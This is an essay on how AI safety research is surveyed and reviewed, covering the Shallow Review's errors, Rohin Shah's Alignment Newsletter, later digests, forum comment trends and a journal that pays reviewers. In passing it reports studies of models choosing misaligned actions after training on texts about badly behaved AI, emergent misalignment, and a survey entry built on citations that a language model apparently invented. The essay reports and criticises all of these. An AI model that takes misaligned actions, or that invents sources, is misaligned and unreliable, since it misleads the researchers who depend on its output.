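The most striking error in the 2025 Shallow Review was in its entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment. A commenter familiar with the company's work said that all three papers in the entry had made-up titles, though the links led to real AE Studio papers. One invented title was the plausible-sounding "Learning Representations of Alignment". One of the real papers is called "Momentum Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models".

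The entry also cited a critique that did not exist, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". Its web address contained the words "example-critique" and did not work. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced all this, and did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

The team has since corrected the entry. The version on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, gives the three real titles and no critique. The team had used language models to extract details such as titles from web pages, one simple task at a time, and had described the results as "closely watched and reviewed". A mistake at that stage could explain false titles with correct links, but not a critique with no source page.

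Lack of time is not a good explanation either. The entry covered only three papers, which left about 40 minutes for each, and anyone who opened the links would have noticed the wrong titles at once. The draft had gone through two rounds of outside review, but reviewers who know a subject tend to look for missing papers and unfair descriptions, and may not think to check whether the listed papers exist.

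Smaller errors remained in July 2026. Inoculation prompting is a training method that asks a model to misbehave mildly so that it does not learn to misbehave in general. The review credits a paper on this method to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one entry and to Said Boulite and colleagues in another. The second entry also seems to misattribute a paper on unsupervised elicitation. The entry on attacking models lists two items twice. These errors matter to readers who choose papers by author or judge how active an agenda is by counting the papers in its entry.

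Larks's reviews also had errors that remained after drafting and outside review. In 2021 a board member of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative pointed out that Larks had confused the initiative's board with the advisers of a separate fund. Another commenter noted that Larks had treated a paper as the work of outsiders although its lead author had written it as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Larks corrected the first mistake in both published copies.

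Missing work in a survey is harder to notice than a wrong title. One researcher's agenda had its own entry in the 2023 list but was missing from the 2024 list, though the researcher was still working on it. The researcher mentioned this in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, and the reviewers restored the entry. Someone who had left the field's forums, or never used them, would probably not have noticed the omission or known where to report it.

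Search terms can also miss a paper that belongs in the survey. Larks gave an example from 2021, a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues on systems that learn by imitation. A post on the Alignment Forum explained that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that have developed goals of their own. But the paper never used the word "mesa", so a search for that term would have found only the post. Larks thought the paper's academic reviewers might be the reason the word was missing.

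Work that a survey includes can still be hard to find under its headings. The 2025 review has three entries for "other" work, on interpretability, evaluations and corrigibility, which together list 48 papers and posts. It also gives separate entries to agendas of very different sizes. The team estimates that more than 500 people adjust models' behaviour through ordinary post-training or similar methods, while fewer than ten may study how stories about AI influence the models trained on them.

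The categories change from year to year. In 2024 the main division was between understanding AI systems and controlling them, and in 2025 it was between methods that look inside a model and methods that do not. The team tried having a language model build categories from the papers themselves, but the results were not very good. Categories made by people can favor the areas they know best. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI warned that their *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) was probably biased towards familiar subjects and asked readers to suggest what was missing.

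A complete survey is too long to read. Gavin called the 2023 review "unreadably long" and expected people to search it for particular words. The 2024 review had an estimated reading time of 49 minutes on LessWrong, and one reader asked for a table that would fit on a single screen. The 2025 team admitted that its review was still too long, and provided a website and a spreadsheet. These work well for people who know what they are looking for, but are less useful to the people who most need a survey, those who have never heard the name of the relevant agenda.

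### What a survey can replace

The Shallow Reviews can save a newcomer weeks of finding out who works on a subject and where their papers are. They are much less useful for learning each paper's claims. The 2025 review summarises agendas, but for most papers it gives only a title and authors. Someone who read every word of it would still be far from knowing the whole literature. Larks's paragraphs gave readers a better understanding of the papers they covered.

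A map of agendas also does not show which results are true. One example is the 2025 entry on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Its theory of change is that erasing such knowledge would be cheaper than training a new model. The 18 papers listed there include several new methods for doing this, as well as "Unlearning Isn't Deletion" and "Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think". Existing tests of unlearning are inconclusive, according to a critique the entry cites.

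These titles show that researchers disagree, but a reader has to open the papers and compare their tests to find out whether any of the new methods survives the criticism. A paper that proposes a method and a paper that refutes it each take up one line, so a long list may mean that an agenda is succeeding or that people keep finding problems with it.

The estimated number of researchers working on an idea does not establish whether it works either, because people may spend years on it before anyone shows that it fails. The review has a "graveyard" for inactive agendas, but the entries are little more than names, so readers can't tell from them whether an idea failed, lost its funding or lost its main researcher.

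Critiques could fill some of these gaps, and the 2025 team searched for them in several ways. It found few technical critiques and suspected it had missed many. An entry without a critique may therefore describe sound work, work that nobody has examined closely, or work whose critics the team did not find. The team also warned readers not to treat a paper's absence from the survey as strong evidence against the paper.

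Larks offered verdicts, but nobody who covers hundreds of papers can check every result. Someone surveying a single question can evaluate the papers better because they have time to compare methods and look for conflicting results.

### Checking whether a survey is complete

No survey of the field includes everything, so it is more useful to ask what a survey was meant to cover and how much of that it includes, which a reader can check in an afternoon.

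1. Look for the inclusion rule and the date of the last search. A review from 2025 may describe the field as it was in 2023. If there is no rule, a claim to be complete has no clear meaning.

2. Choose about ten papers that ought to qualify and look them up. They should come from different outlets and use different vocabularies. A survey that has all five forum posts and none of the five conference papers has a gap that its total would not reveal.

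3. Compare it with another survey of the same subject. Suppose the second has 200 papers that fit the first one's rule, and the first includes 120 of them. The first has then found about 60% of the literature, so if it lists 800 papers, there are probably about 1,300 in all. These figures are invented, and the method assumes that the two surveys searched independently. If both used the same reading lists, they will share more papers and seem more complete than they are.

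4. Examine some of the rejected papers, if the authors have published them. The 2025 Shallow Review team released its 3,300 candidates, of which it rejected about 2,500. If five out of a random 100 rejected papers turned out to be relevant, the team would have wrongly excluded about 125. This test can't find papers that never entered the collection.

5. Open the links in several entries and compare the titles and authors. This is a good way to discover widespread errors, but it can easily miss a single bad entry. Someone who had checked ten of the 74 entries at random would have had only a 14% chance of including the one on AE Studio.

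6. Work out how much time the authors had for each paper. At two minutes, they may have confirmed that it exists and belongs in the category. At twenty, they could have learned its main claim. If they say which results hold up, ask who spent the many hours needed to check them.

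## Running a newsletter that covers the field

A yearly survey may reach readers many months after a paper comes out. Rohin Shah did much of the same work week by week in the Alignment Newsletter, which ran for 173 issues between April 2018 and July 2022.

The newsletter began at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah was a PhD student. At a seminar, someone suggested that the researchers take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah already had a system for this and volunteered to do it alone, adding a short summary of each paper and a note on who should read it. For almost two months, Shah sent the newsletter only to colleagues. By the fourth internal issue, Shah had realised that summarising every link was impossible and started sending some without a summary. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018, to Shah and one test recipient.

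### How Shah produced an issue

Shah found academic papers mainly through the recommendation site Arxiv Sanity, but by April 2019 it had more or less stopped working for Shah, who did not know why. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* asks readers for other ways to find papers. If none turned up, Shah considered summarising any academic papers that looked interesting, regardless of age. Subscribers would have had trouble noticing that papers were missing, since they relied on the newsletter to learn what was new.

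A typical entry had a summary and a separate opinion, which gave Shah's own views. The summary contained only statements that the paper's authors would agree with. Shah usually left out minor claims that seemed wrong, but included central claims even when disagreeing with them. Authors often saw a draft, and most asked only for small corrections.

For example, a 2021 entry on research by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues let readers learn the paper's claim, the reasoning behind it and a possible weakness without opening the paper. Suppose a robot passes a person on the right and its designers want it to pass on the left. If they can only shift its path a little at a time, at some point the path will run straight into the person. According to the summary, retraining a neural network may get stuck in the same way, because training also proceeds by small changes. The researchers' remedy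 was to train the robot in a simulation without the penalty for collisions, then bring the penalty back gradually. In the opinion, Shah wondered whether the problem would persist in large networks, since a network that evaluates both sides and then picks one might need only a small change to pick the other.

Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's most important feature. Many papers are written to impress, and even honest authors tend to overrate the importance of their ideas, so readers benefit from the opinion of a researcher who wasn't involved. But Shah kept strong criticism out of the public issues and put it in a private edition for CHAI, partly because Shah's first objections were often mistaken. After disliking a paper, Shah expected to think better of it nine times out of ten once its authors had explained it. Shah also wanted to avoid alienating people. Shah acknowledged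 that the public opinions could therefore give a wrong impression of Shah's views.

Everything then went into a public spreadsheet, and a script turned the new rows into an email. The script also caught some mistakes, such as an opinion without a summary. Shah wanted people to think of the spreadsheet as the main product and the newsletter as a weekly list of changes to it. A researcher who found an unfamiliar paper could search for its title and read the summary before deciding whether to read the paper. Shah searched the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to recall an opinion about something read long before.

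### What it cost and who read it

By early 2019 Shah was spending 15 hours on each issue, and two other contributors, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, were spending another two to five hours between them. Shah would have done some of the reading anyway. At first the newsletter took four or five hours a week beyond that, but a year later, when Shah was less keen to read papers, it took eight to ten. The extra time over the first year came to 300 to 400 hours.

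If 100 researchers used the newsletter, it would have made up for that time by saving each of them three or four hours a year, or about four minutes an issue. That seems easy to achieve, but Shah had no way to measure it. Shah was fairly sure that the newsletter improved the reputation of the field and of CHAI, but did not think this alone would justify the work.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
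| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened an issue | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| Share who clicked on a link | 10 to 15% | About 4% |
| People who opened an issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| People who clicked on a link (worked out from the shares) | 90 to 130 | About 100 |

The number of people who opened an issue doubled in two years, but the number who went on to any of the papers hardly changed. Shah thought this was because the summaries had become more thorough, so readers needed the originals less, and because each issue had fewer items that might interest them. If so, more people were relying on Shah's account of a paper without looking at it. These figures exclude anyone who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter.

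Most subscribers were probably not the technical safety researchers Shah was writing for. In 2019 Shah looked up 25 randomly chosen subscribers. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, two were AI researchers sympathetic to it, and six were researchers with no obvious public interest in the subject. The rest included students, people at AI startups and five whom Shah could not easily find. The list had grown past 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry.

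### Fewer papers, explained at greater length

By the summer of 2019 the newsletter was appearing only every other week, and Shah had a backlog of more than 100 articles that seemed worth sending. In August, *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019) asked for people willing to write at least 20 summaries each. More research was coming out, while Shah had other work that seemed more important and was learning less from reading papers than before.

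Shah also wanted new writers because they would bring a wider range of opinions as well as more hours. He said that after a year of reading he had developed firm and somewhat unusual views, and had become worse at seeing a paper as its authors saw it. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reports that by late September eight people were writing summaries, with the option of being paid, and Georg Arndt had taken over publishing.

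The new contributors were easier to train than Shah had expected. Most wrote a fair number of good summaries, and the newsletter became weekly again while taking less of Shah's time. But by April 2021 more than half had stopped writing, and the others wrote only occasionally. Keeping the arrangement going would have required recruiting new people from time to time. Shah considered it a success but let it lapse because the newsletter had changed and needed fewer writers.

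Early summaries were mostly what Shah called advertisements, which stated a paper's problem and results so that readers could decide whether to read it. Over time Shah wrote more explanations, which also taught the key idea, so that readers could skip the paper. A few subjects took up a whole issue.

Shah also became more selective. At first a few subfields seemed relevant to alignment, especially methods for learning what people want, and Shah tried to cover most of the good work in them. Later many more seemed promising, and Shah saw "basically no hope" of keeping up with all of them. In 2021 Shah still tried to include almost every good new paper or post directly about alignment, but chose among the other relevant work by quickly judging how exciting each paper looked.

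Shah considered an article good if it had a new idea and decent evidence that the idea was true or worth considering. A replication would usually not qualify unless Shah had doubted the original result, so subscribers could learn about an experiment without hearing that someone had repeated it.

Readers seem to have valued the breadth that Shah was giving up. In an April 2021 survey with 66 responses, the most common comment about the newsletter's value was that it helped people keep up with the field, especially with work that was not on the Alignment Forum. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the newsletter as a whole 4.47, the ordinary summaries 4.27, and the issues on a single subject lowest, at 3.88. The respondents were self-selected, and people who worked in the field were more likely to answer, but those people were also the readers Shah most wanted to help.

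Shah warned subscribers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work, because the selection depended partly on Shah's own views. Even readers who shared those views could not rely on the selection, since Shah often misjudged a paper's importance and usually thought more of it after talking to the authors.

At the top of each issue, Shah highlighted pieces that most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading. A paper of practical tips for training models on human feedback could matter a great deal to the world and still not be a highlight, because most of those researchers did not train such models. A funder who judged organisations by counting their appearances in the newsletter would have undervalued this kind of work.

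### The end of the newsletter

In 2019 one commenter on the retrospective predicted that editing the newsletter could soon become a full-time job, but Shah never made it one. *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022) came out in early July, several months after issue 171, with the title "Sorry for the long hiatus!" Shah had been very busy and also admitted to being "a bit tired of writing it." The issue contained job advertisements and other announcements but no research summaries.

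Shah intended to resume but did not promise a weekly schedule. Issue 173, the last, followed on 21 July with long summaries of recent work on language models. In February 2026 it was still the latest episode of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, on which Robert Miles read the issues aloud.

The growth of the literature was only part of the reason. Shah had already adapted to it by covering less, and the only reasons given in the 2022 statement were lack of time and motivation. But the newsletter depended on one person's willingness to keep reading. In 2019 a reader had told Shah that without it they would not know how to find all the relevant new papers and posts.

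### When everyone reads the same summary

Shah worried most about information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it and then take the general agreement as further evidence. If Shah misread an experiment and 100 researchers read the summary, each of them might later hear the same claim from several colleagues and become more confident in it, even though they had all learned it from the same paragraph.

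Shah was not very worried about this. The newsletter contained so many ideas that readers would forget most of them, so only a broad idea repeated in many issues could spread this way. The best candidate was Shah's own opposition to the view of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the subject. After a year of the newsletter, Shah still found that view widespread among researchers. Shah also doubted that experienced researchers would accept a broad idea just because others did, though they might give it too much weight.

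One reader thought the risk was even lower because each opinion was clearly labelled as Shah's and often differed from what the paper's authors believed. Shah replied that people can also see who wrote a newspaper article, yet many still believe it uncritically. The reader also made a better suggestion, which was to have two contributors write different opinions of the same paper so that subscribers would see at once that they had to judge for themselves.

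Shah's reasons are convincing for broad ideas, on which researchers already have views, but less so for a technical mistake about an unfamiliar subfield. The newsletter's main purpose was to tell researchers about work outside their own area, where they were least able to spot an error and least likely to read the original. Such a mistake could do damage by leading even a few people to drop a good idea or build on a bad one.

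Comments from specialists might have caught these mistakes, but there were very few. In 2019 Shah received a comment on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks, not counting those from one colleague. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) collects the 173 issues on LessWrong, where nearly half have no comments. The issues have just over 500 comments in total, and 95 are on one issue from the turn of 2020. Its headline item was about why AI risk might be solved without extra effort from longtermists, people who give priority to the long-term future. Readers seldom responded to an ordinary summary of a technical paper, though they were evidently willing to argue about a broad claim.

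Shah hoped this silence meant the summaries were right, but saw that readers might also have stayed quiet because they were learning nothing new. One regular reader thought people had little reason to comment, because most subscribers read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment on the website, and those who did see it might not care about the particular paper. The reader also felt less need to correct Shah because Shah's opinions were never very negative, and suggested giving each important paper its own page on the Alignment Forum, where people interested in it could discuss it. Shah thought the idea was worth trying but expected hardly anyone else to comment.

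Shah knew of very few mistakes in the newsletter and attributed this mainly to the lack of feedback. Subscriber numbers and survey ratings show that people found it useful, but not whether they formed correct beliefs or changed what they worked on. A better test would have been to ask readers about the claims of papers they knew only from the newsletter, and compare their answers with the papers.

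### The newsletters of 2026

The closest current equivalent to Shah's weekly search for new papers is *The Guardrail*, a free website that automatically collects new papers from arXiv every day. It uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each paper is relevant to AI safety, sort it into one of ten areas, such as interpretability or governance, and condense its abstract into a sentence or two. A weekly email lists the ten papers that rank highest for significance and novelty. The site's developer built it to avoid scanning hundreds of abstracts by hand, and concedes that the model is imperfect but believes it catches most relevant papers.

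From 12 January to 29 March 2026, The Guardrail screened between 664 and 1,352 papers a week, averaging about 880. A person spending one minute on each abstract would need almost 15 hours a week, as long as Shah spent on a whole issue. Most of these papers can't be about alignment, because 880 a week is about one in six of all arXiv submissions, on any subject. The ten papers chosen for each email are often about security. The first paper in an April issue of The Guardrail (2026) is on attacks by malicious services that sit between a user's AI agent and the model it runs on. In the week to 10 May, it picked ten papers out of 839, mainly on testing models, making them robust and attacking AI agents.

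An abstract is the authors' own account of why their work matters, so a summary of it will probably be just as flattering. Shah meant his opinions to correct for this. Everyone who relies on the email also depends on the same model's choice of ten papers, which is a new form of the risk Shah described.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* is the nearest successor for readers who want an expert's assessment. Each month, Johannes Gasteiger, who works on alignment science at Anthropic, selects machine learning research, mainly on the most advanced models. He leaves out posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2024), he recommended it to people who mostly followed the forum and might miss research from elsewhere.

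Gasteiger explains each paper in detail and points out its limitations. The selection for January 2026, *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), covers seven papers. One of them tests whether a model behaves worse after training on texts about badly behaved AI. In that paper, a model trained on ordinary data chose misaligned actions 45% of the time, and adding invented texts about well-behaved AI cut this to 9%. Gasteiger considers the main finding well supported, but notes that the models were small, that each version was trained only once, and that the tests used multiple-choice questions instead of observing what the models did.

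Five of the seven papers have authors at Anthropic, Gasteiger's employer. Gasteiger may find colleagues' work easier to notice and appreciate, but Anthropic also publishes a great deal on advanced models, and one issue isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The series may have stopped. In June 2026, Reletter's entry for *AI Safety at the Frontier* listed 29 issues, the latest four months old.

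The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which covers news about AI safety but few research papers. It reached issue 79 in 2026, and its headlines that year were about cyberattacks, new models, a lawsuit and the Pope's encyclical. Only one of the 12 headlines from issue 68 onwards announced research findings, on the wellbeing of AI systems.

| Newsletter | Who chooses | Frequency | What it covers | How items are chosen | Latest known issue |
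|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter, as of 2021 | Shah | Weekly | Papers and forum posts on alignment, and some other AI research | New, well supported and useful to alignment researchers, in Shah's view | July 2022 |
| The Guardrail | A language model | Weekly | arXiv papers on AI safety | Ten ranked highest for significance and novelty, from several hundred or more | May 2026 |
| AI Safety at the Frontier | Gasteiger | Monthly | Papers, mainly on advanced models | Personal judgement | Papers of January 2026 |
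| AI Safety Newsletter | Center for AI Safety | 12 issues in 2026, up to number 79 | News and policy, with some research | Mostly current events | Number 79, in 2026 |

There are smaller services too. In August 2025, Xerxes Dotiwalla was publishing a weekly selection of papers in *AI Safety Papers*. In 2026, the website Alignment Research Feed was listing posts and organisations' newsletters with very short summaries, so it included some of the informal writing that the paper digests omit.

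None of these covers the whole field. The Guardrail searches most widely, but its weekly choice comes only from arXiv, so it misses forum posts and anything companies publish only on their own sites. Gasteiger offers informed opinions on a handful of papers a month. A reader could combine several of these services to cover both papers and posts, but would get an expert's opinion on very few of them.

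## Getting an idea criticised

Shah's newsletter drew few corrections from its readers, and some researchers who publish original alignment work also get little critical response. One can assess whether an idea gets less criticism now than in 2019 by counting the people who respond, looking at how closely they examine the argument, or checking whether anyone has tested the central claim. These measures can give different answers. A post can get thirty comments without anyone reading it carefully, and several people may have read a paper closely before it came out even if nobody commented on it afterwards.

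### How many people respond

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of comments on the Alignment Forum. When the forum opened in 2018, its team asked people how much they expected to write there. The 34 respondents' predictions came to 3.2 comments and 0.99 posts a day, or about three comments per post. The forum later averaged up to 580 posts a year, or 1.6 a day, so 3.2 comments a day would have meant an average of two comments per post.

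Complaints about posts getting few comments are older than the growth of the literature. In the comments on *History of LessWrong*, a set of graphs of the site's activity from about 2018, one reader noticed that posts per day were stable while comments per post were slowly falling. Another missed having hundreds of comments a day, and found it strange that even alignment posts were getting so few compared with the decision theory posts of earlier years.

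A small sample gives some idea of what has happened since. LessWrong published 50 posts on all subjects in just over eight days ending 20 January 2019, and 50 in just under four days ending 11 January 2026. The table covers the posts in each period that were clearly about alignment, excluding newsletters and announcements.

| | January 2019 | January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alignment posts | 10 | 8 |
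| Comments on the typical (median) post | 9 | 4 |
| Posts with no comments | 0 | 2 |
| Comments on all the alignment posts | 85 | 43 |
| Comments per day | About 10 | About 11 |

Readers wrote roughly as many comments a day in 2026 as before, but there were more posts, so the typical post received fewer than half as many.

The sample is far too small to be conclusive. Shah and Paul Christiano, both already well known in the field, wrote seven of the ten posts from 2019, and the 2019 posts have had years longer to collect comments. Deciding which posts are about alignment also takes some judgement, though adding five borderline posts from 2026 leaves the median at 4. A comment may also be a question, a word of thanks or the author's own reply rather than criticism.

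In 2026 the comments also went mainly to popular posts. The three posts that scored more than 50 points received 29 of the 43 comments, and the two lowest-scoring posts received none. The 2019 posts showed no such pattern. The two highest-scoring posts had three comments and one comment, while the lowest-scoring post had 18. With so few posts this could be chance, and a lively discussion may also attract votes.

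Even a high score does not guarantee a response. In July 2022 David Udell and Evan Hubinger posted a research agenda on LessWrong that reached 50 points without a comment. Earlier that year, *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* described a similar case. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author had proposed a formal theory of naturalised induction, the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that includes it. The problem had been open for years and theirs was apparently the first formal solution, but after more than five weeks nobody had commented. Kosoy mentioned this on a weekly call between researchers and seemed disappointed.

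The call prompted a search of about 200 forum posts for others like it. A post qualified if it was original research, was more than two weeks old, had at least 20 points, and had no forum comments or links from other forum posts, except those by its own authors. Enough posts qualified to make a list. Some may not have needed comments, because a post can be popular, simple and complete. But once a post has left the front page without being linked to, readers have no reason to look at it again.

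One reader said they had seen Kosoy's post and really wanted to study it, but the dense, unfamiliar notation made it easy to put off, and then they forgot about it. They also had a new baby and a paper of their own to revise. They said a short comment from someone else explaining the gist would have helped. They suggested letting authors flag a post as needing feedback, so that it would keep returning to the front page until someone responded. Another participant thought authors should be limited to two or three such flags at a time.

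The list itself did some good by leading one person to read and comment on a post about how DeepMind had trained its agents. The list's author expected the problem to get worse as the forum grew.

### How closely commenters read

The Alignment Forum's founders hoped that comments would serve as peer review. The EA Forum's entry on the site (Pablo, 2022) quotes their explanation that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum seemed to offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

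A reviewer can ask whether a piece of work is worth doing or whether its details are right. Academic reviewers are supposed to ask both, but they spend most of their effort on the details, because a typical paper addresses a problem that its discipline already considers important. Commenters on the forums tend to focus on whether the work is worth doing, because alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter. A commenter who finds nothing wrong with a theorem may still think the whole approach is hopeless and say so. An author who wanted a proof checked may therefore get only objections to the approach.

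Shah expected a formal review process on the forum to go the same way. He had often complained that alignment writing was confused or made claims without arguing for them, but he predicted that reviewers would repeat "the same old cruxes and disagreements" instead of discussing details. He also thought typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper, and that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix the problems he had in mind.

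Someone objected that reviewers can help without making fewer mistakes than authors, as long as their mistakes are different. Shah accepted the point but still did not expect reviewers to catch much. The objection seems right in principle, and it also supports choosing critics from outside the author's circle. Sebastian Farquhar, a machine learning researcher, was especially worried that the field was forming cliques whose members felt good about their own work and did not engage with other researchers' concerns. Criticism from someone who thinks differently is uncomfortable and takes effort to use, so authors probably ask for too little of it.

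However, a critic from a distant subfield may have little useful to say about the details of a project, as when a specialist in agent foundations reviews the design of an interpretability experiment. The best critic for checking details is often someone who knows the methods but does not share the author's hopes for the project, and such people are scarce in a small subfield.

People on the forums have tried to organise deeper reviews. LessWrong holds a yearly review, in which users nominate posts from an earlier year, write reviews of them and vote. By then users can see which ideas other people have used. But an author who needs to know about an error can't wait that long, and few alignment posts get a review. Of the 50 LessWrong posts in the January 2019 sample, four have reviews, and none of the ten alignment posts has one.

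Three researchers also tried to review selected Alignment Forum posts as thoroughly as a good academic journal would. The project had stopped by the time one of them answered a question about it under *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*. He still thought peer review mattered a lot, but none of the three had enough time for it. They had volunteered for work that takes days and brings little credit, and the number of posts was growing.

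### What conference reviewers add

When few safety papers went to machine learning conferences, Farquhar gave several reasons why alignment researchers avoided peer-reviewed outlets. Review was so slow that people considered four months a good turnaround. Few reviewers knew alignment, so reviews tended to complain about side issues, and many reviewers made little effort. Many alignment researchers had also never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept, and they stopped submitting after a bad experience or two.

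The steep rise in safety papers at conferences shows that this reluctance has faded, or at least that many other people do not share it. The conferences put all of those papers through formal review, along with the larger number they rejected. By this measure, strangers now examine far more safety research than they did in 2019.

Many conference reviewers have submitted papers themselves, so more safety papers bring more potential reviewers who understand them. This should have eased the shortage of expertise that Farquhar described, but only if the organisers sent safety papers to those reviewers.

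Reviewers often don't know the topic of the papers they review, according to the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it). Because the conference assigned all its reviewers at once, it had to choose them by availability, "not necessarily expertise". It also had to announce all its decisions on one day, even if a reviewer had failed to deliver a review or a paper needed more discussion. In October 2026 it began accepting papers throughout the year, so that an editor who knows the topic can choose each paper's reviewers. Matching reviewers to papers is harder for a general machine learning conference, because it covers the whole subject rather than a single branch.

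None of this shows whether reviews of safety papers have become better or worse. To find out, someone would have to compare reviews from, say, 2019 and 2025 and judge how many of their objections were correct and important.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

Farquhar's remedy was a well-funded journal that paid for careful reviews, rejected unsuitable papers within a week and returned a first review within two. The journal that now exists is a little less hurried. The Alignment Journal gives reviewers a nominal four weeks and pays more to those who finish early. One version of its pay scale works like this:

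- Each reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, not counting appendices.
- An excellent review earns double that amount.
- Each week saved before the deadline adds $100.
- The reviewer who writes a public summary of the reviews earns another $300.

A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the summary. The editors consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable, since a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that price, a thorough review would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost of the research.

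The editors had tried a cheaper version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They paid $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the summary, or about $850 a paper in total. The first reports arrived promptly, but the conference deadline may be part of the reason, so the trial doesn't show how much the money helped. Reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies after the conference, and the editors wondered whether the payment should depend on the whole exchange.

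Two or three experts may spend days reviewing a paper, and then readers learn only that the journal accepted it. The public summary, or "reviewer abstract", reduces this waste by describing the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. Authors don't have to agree with the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept the wording. The editors had feared arguments over these summaries at ODYSSEY, but very few occurred.

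Under this arrangement, the journal publishes criticism only of good papers. If reviewers find a fatal flaw and the journal rejects the paper, the discussion stays confidential while the preprint stays online. The journal requires a preprint of every submission, except types of paper that preprint servers refuse. Reviewers may be able to adapt their own comments and post them publicly, but they don't have to, and the policy was still tentative when the editors described it.

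Reviewers stay anonymous during the review so that junior researchers can criticise senior ones without fear. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. The journal also lists submissions publicly and lets anyone offer to review one. This borrows one of the best features of a forum, where the people who respond are those interested in the subject.

The journal will not help most authors. According to the Alignment Journal's statement of scope, a submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem or a precise conceptual argument would pass. The editors will usually decline the following without review:

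- reports of what someone found inside a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of a model's abilities or tendencies that bring no conceptual advance
- new benchmarks and datasets
- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory

Much of the safety work at conferences is of these kinds. The journal best suits theorists, whose work conferences tend to neglect and forum readers find hard to follow. Kosoy, whose post went five weeks without a comment, is one of the journal's eight senior editors.

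The editors also want more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason. This could give critics a citable publication for showing that somebody else was wrong, which the forums do not offer.

It is too early to judge the results of paying reviewers. The Alignment Journal opened to all authors on 22 October 2026. That month its homepage listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Two of the papers had none. A critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI had the most, with two of the three it needed. The papers had only just appeared on the page and could hardly have had full panels, so the shortage doesn't show that the payments have failed, only that recruiting reviewers still takes time when the journal pays them.

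### Whether anyone tests the claim

A reviewer who reads a paper closely may find a gap in the argument, but usually trusts the reported data. An independent test goes further, because someone other than the authors repeats the experiment, audits the evidence or tries to break the method.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for signs of such tests in ten alignment papers. Four were on training models with human feedback, three on safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

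The 95% confidence interval for this result runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie argues that the practice can't be common even at the upper end. But if one alignment paper in ten cited such a test, a random sample of ten, the size used here, would still contain none about 35% of the time. Navaie was also the only person who classified the papers, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two people classifying each, is under way.

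A more basic problem with the measure is that a paper can't cite a replication done after it appears, which is when most replications happen. The pilot therefore shows that these authors did not report an outside test when they published, but not whether anyone tested their claims later. To find that out, one would have to search the later papers that cite each of the ten for attempts to repeat or refute the result.

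Authors in the pilot were much more willing to criticise their own work. Nine of the ten papers had a substantive discussion of their limitations. Only four reported how their method performed in the worst case or against an adversary. These were the three red-teaming papers and the one on robustness, areas where such tests are the subject of the research. None of the papers on human feedback or interpretability reported such results.

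Navaie wants anyone who makes a major safety claim to commission at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate it. Navaie argues that safety research often has to show that something will not happen, and that a system that has passed its own developers' tests may fail someone else's. This argument is persuasive for a claim that a company will rely on when it releases a model. Hostile replication would be excessive for an early idea in a forum post, but Navaie does scale the requirements to what is at stake. A research team that adopted them alone would lose time to its competitors, so Navaie looks to institutions such as funders and conferences to apply them.

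Some well-known results do get tested. For example, later researchers found a flaw in the work on editing facts inside a language model. In the January 2026 sample, one of the most discussed posts called for a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment, a much-studied effect in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more generally. In both cases the critics examined how the original researchers had measured success, the sort of detail that forum comments often miss.

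Critics have good reasons to choose famous papers. People will read a refutation of a famous paper at once, while a refutation of an obscure paper may interest only the people who wrote that paper. Famous papers are also more likely to come with code that other people have already got working. The editors of the Alignment Journal have the same impression of informally published work.

Criticism has probably concentrated on prominent work rather than declined everywhere. The evidence is a handful of examples, one pilot study and the opinions of editors who want to change the situation. A proper test would take 50 well-known papers and 50 ordinary ones from the same year and count the serious attempts to check each. If the pattern is real, a famous claim that nobody has refuted has probably survived some attempts, while an obscure one may never have faced any.

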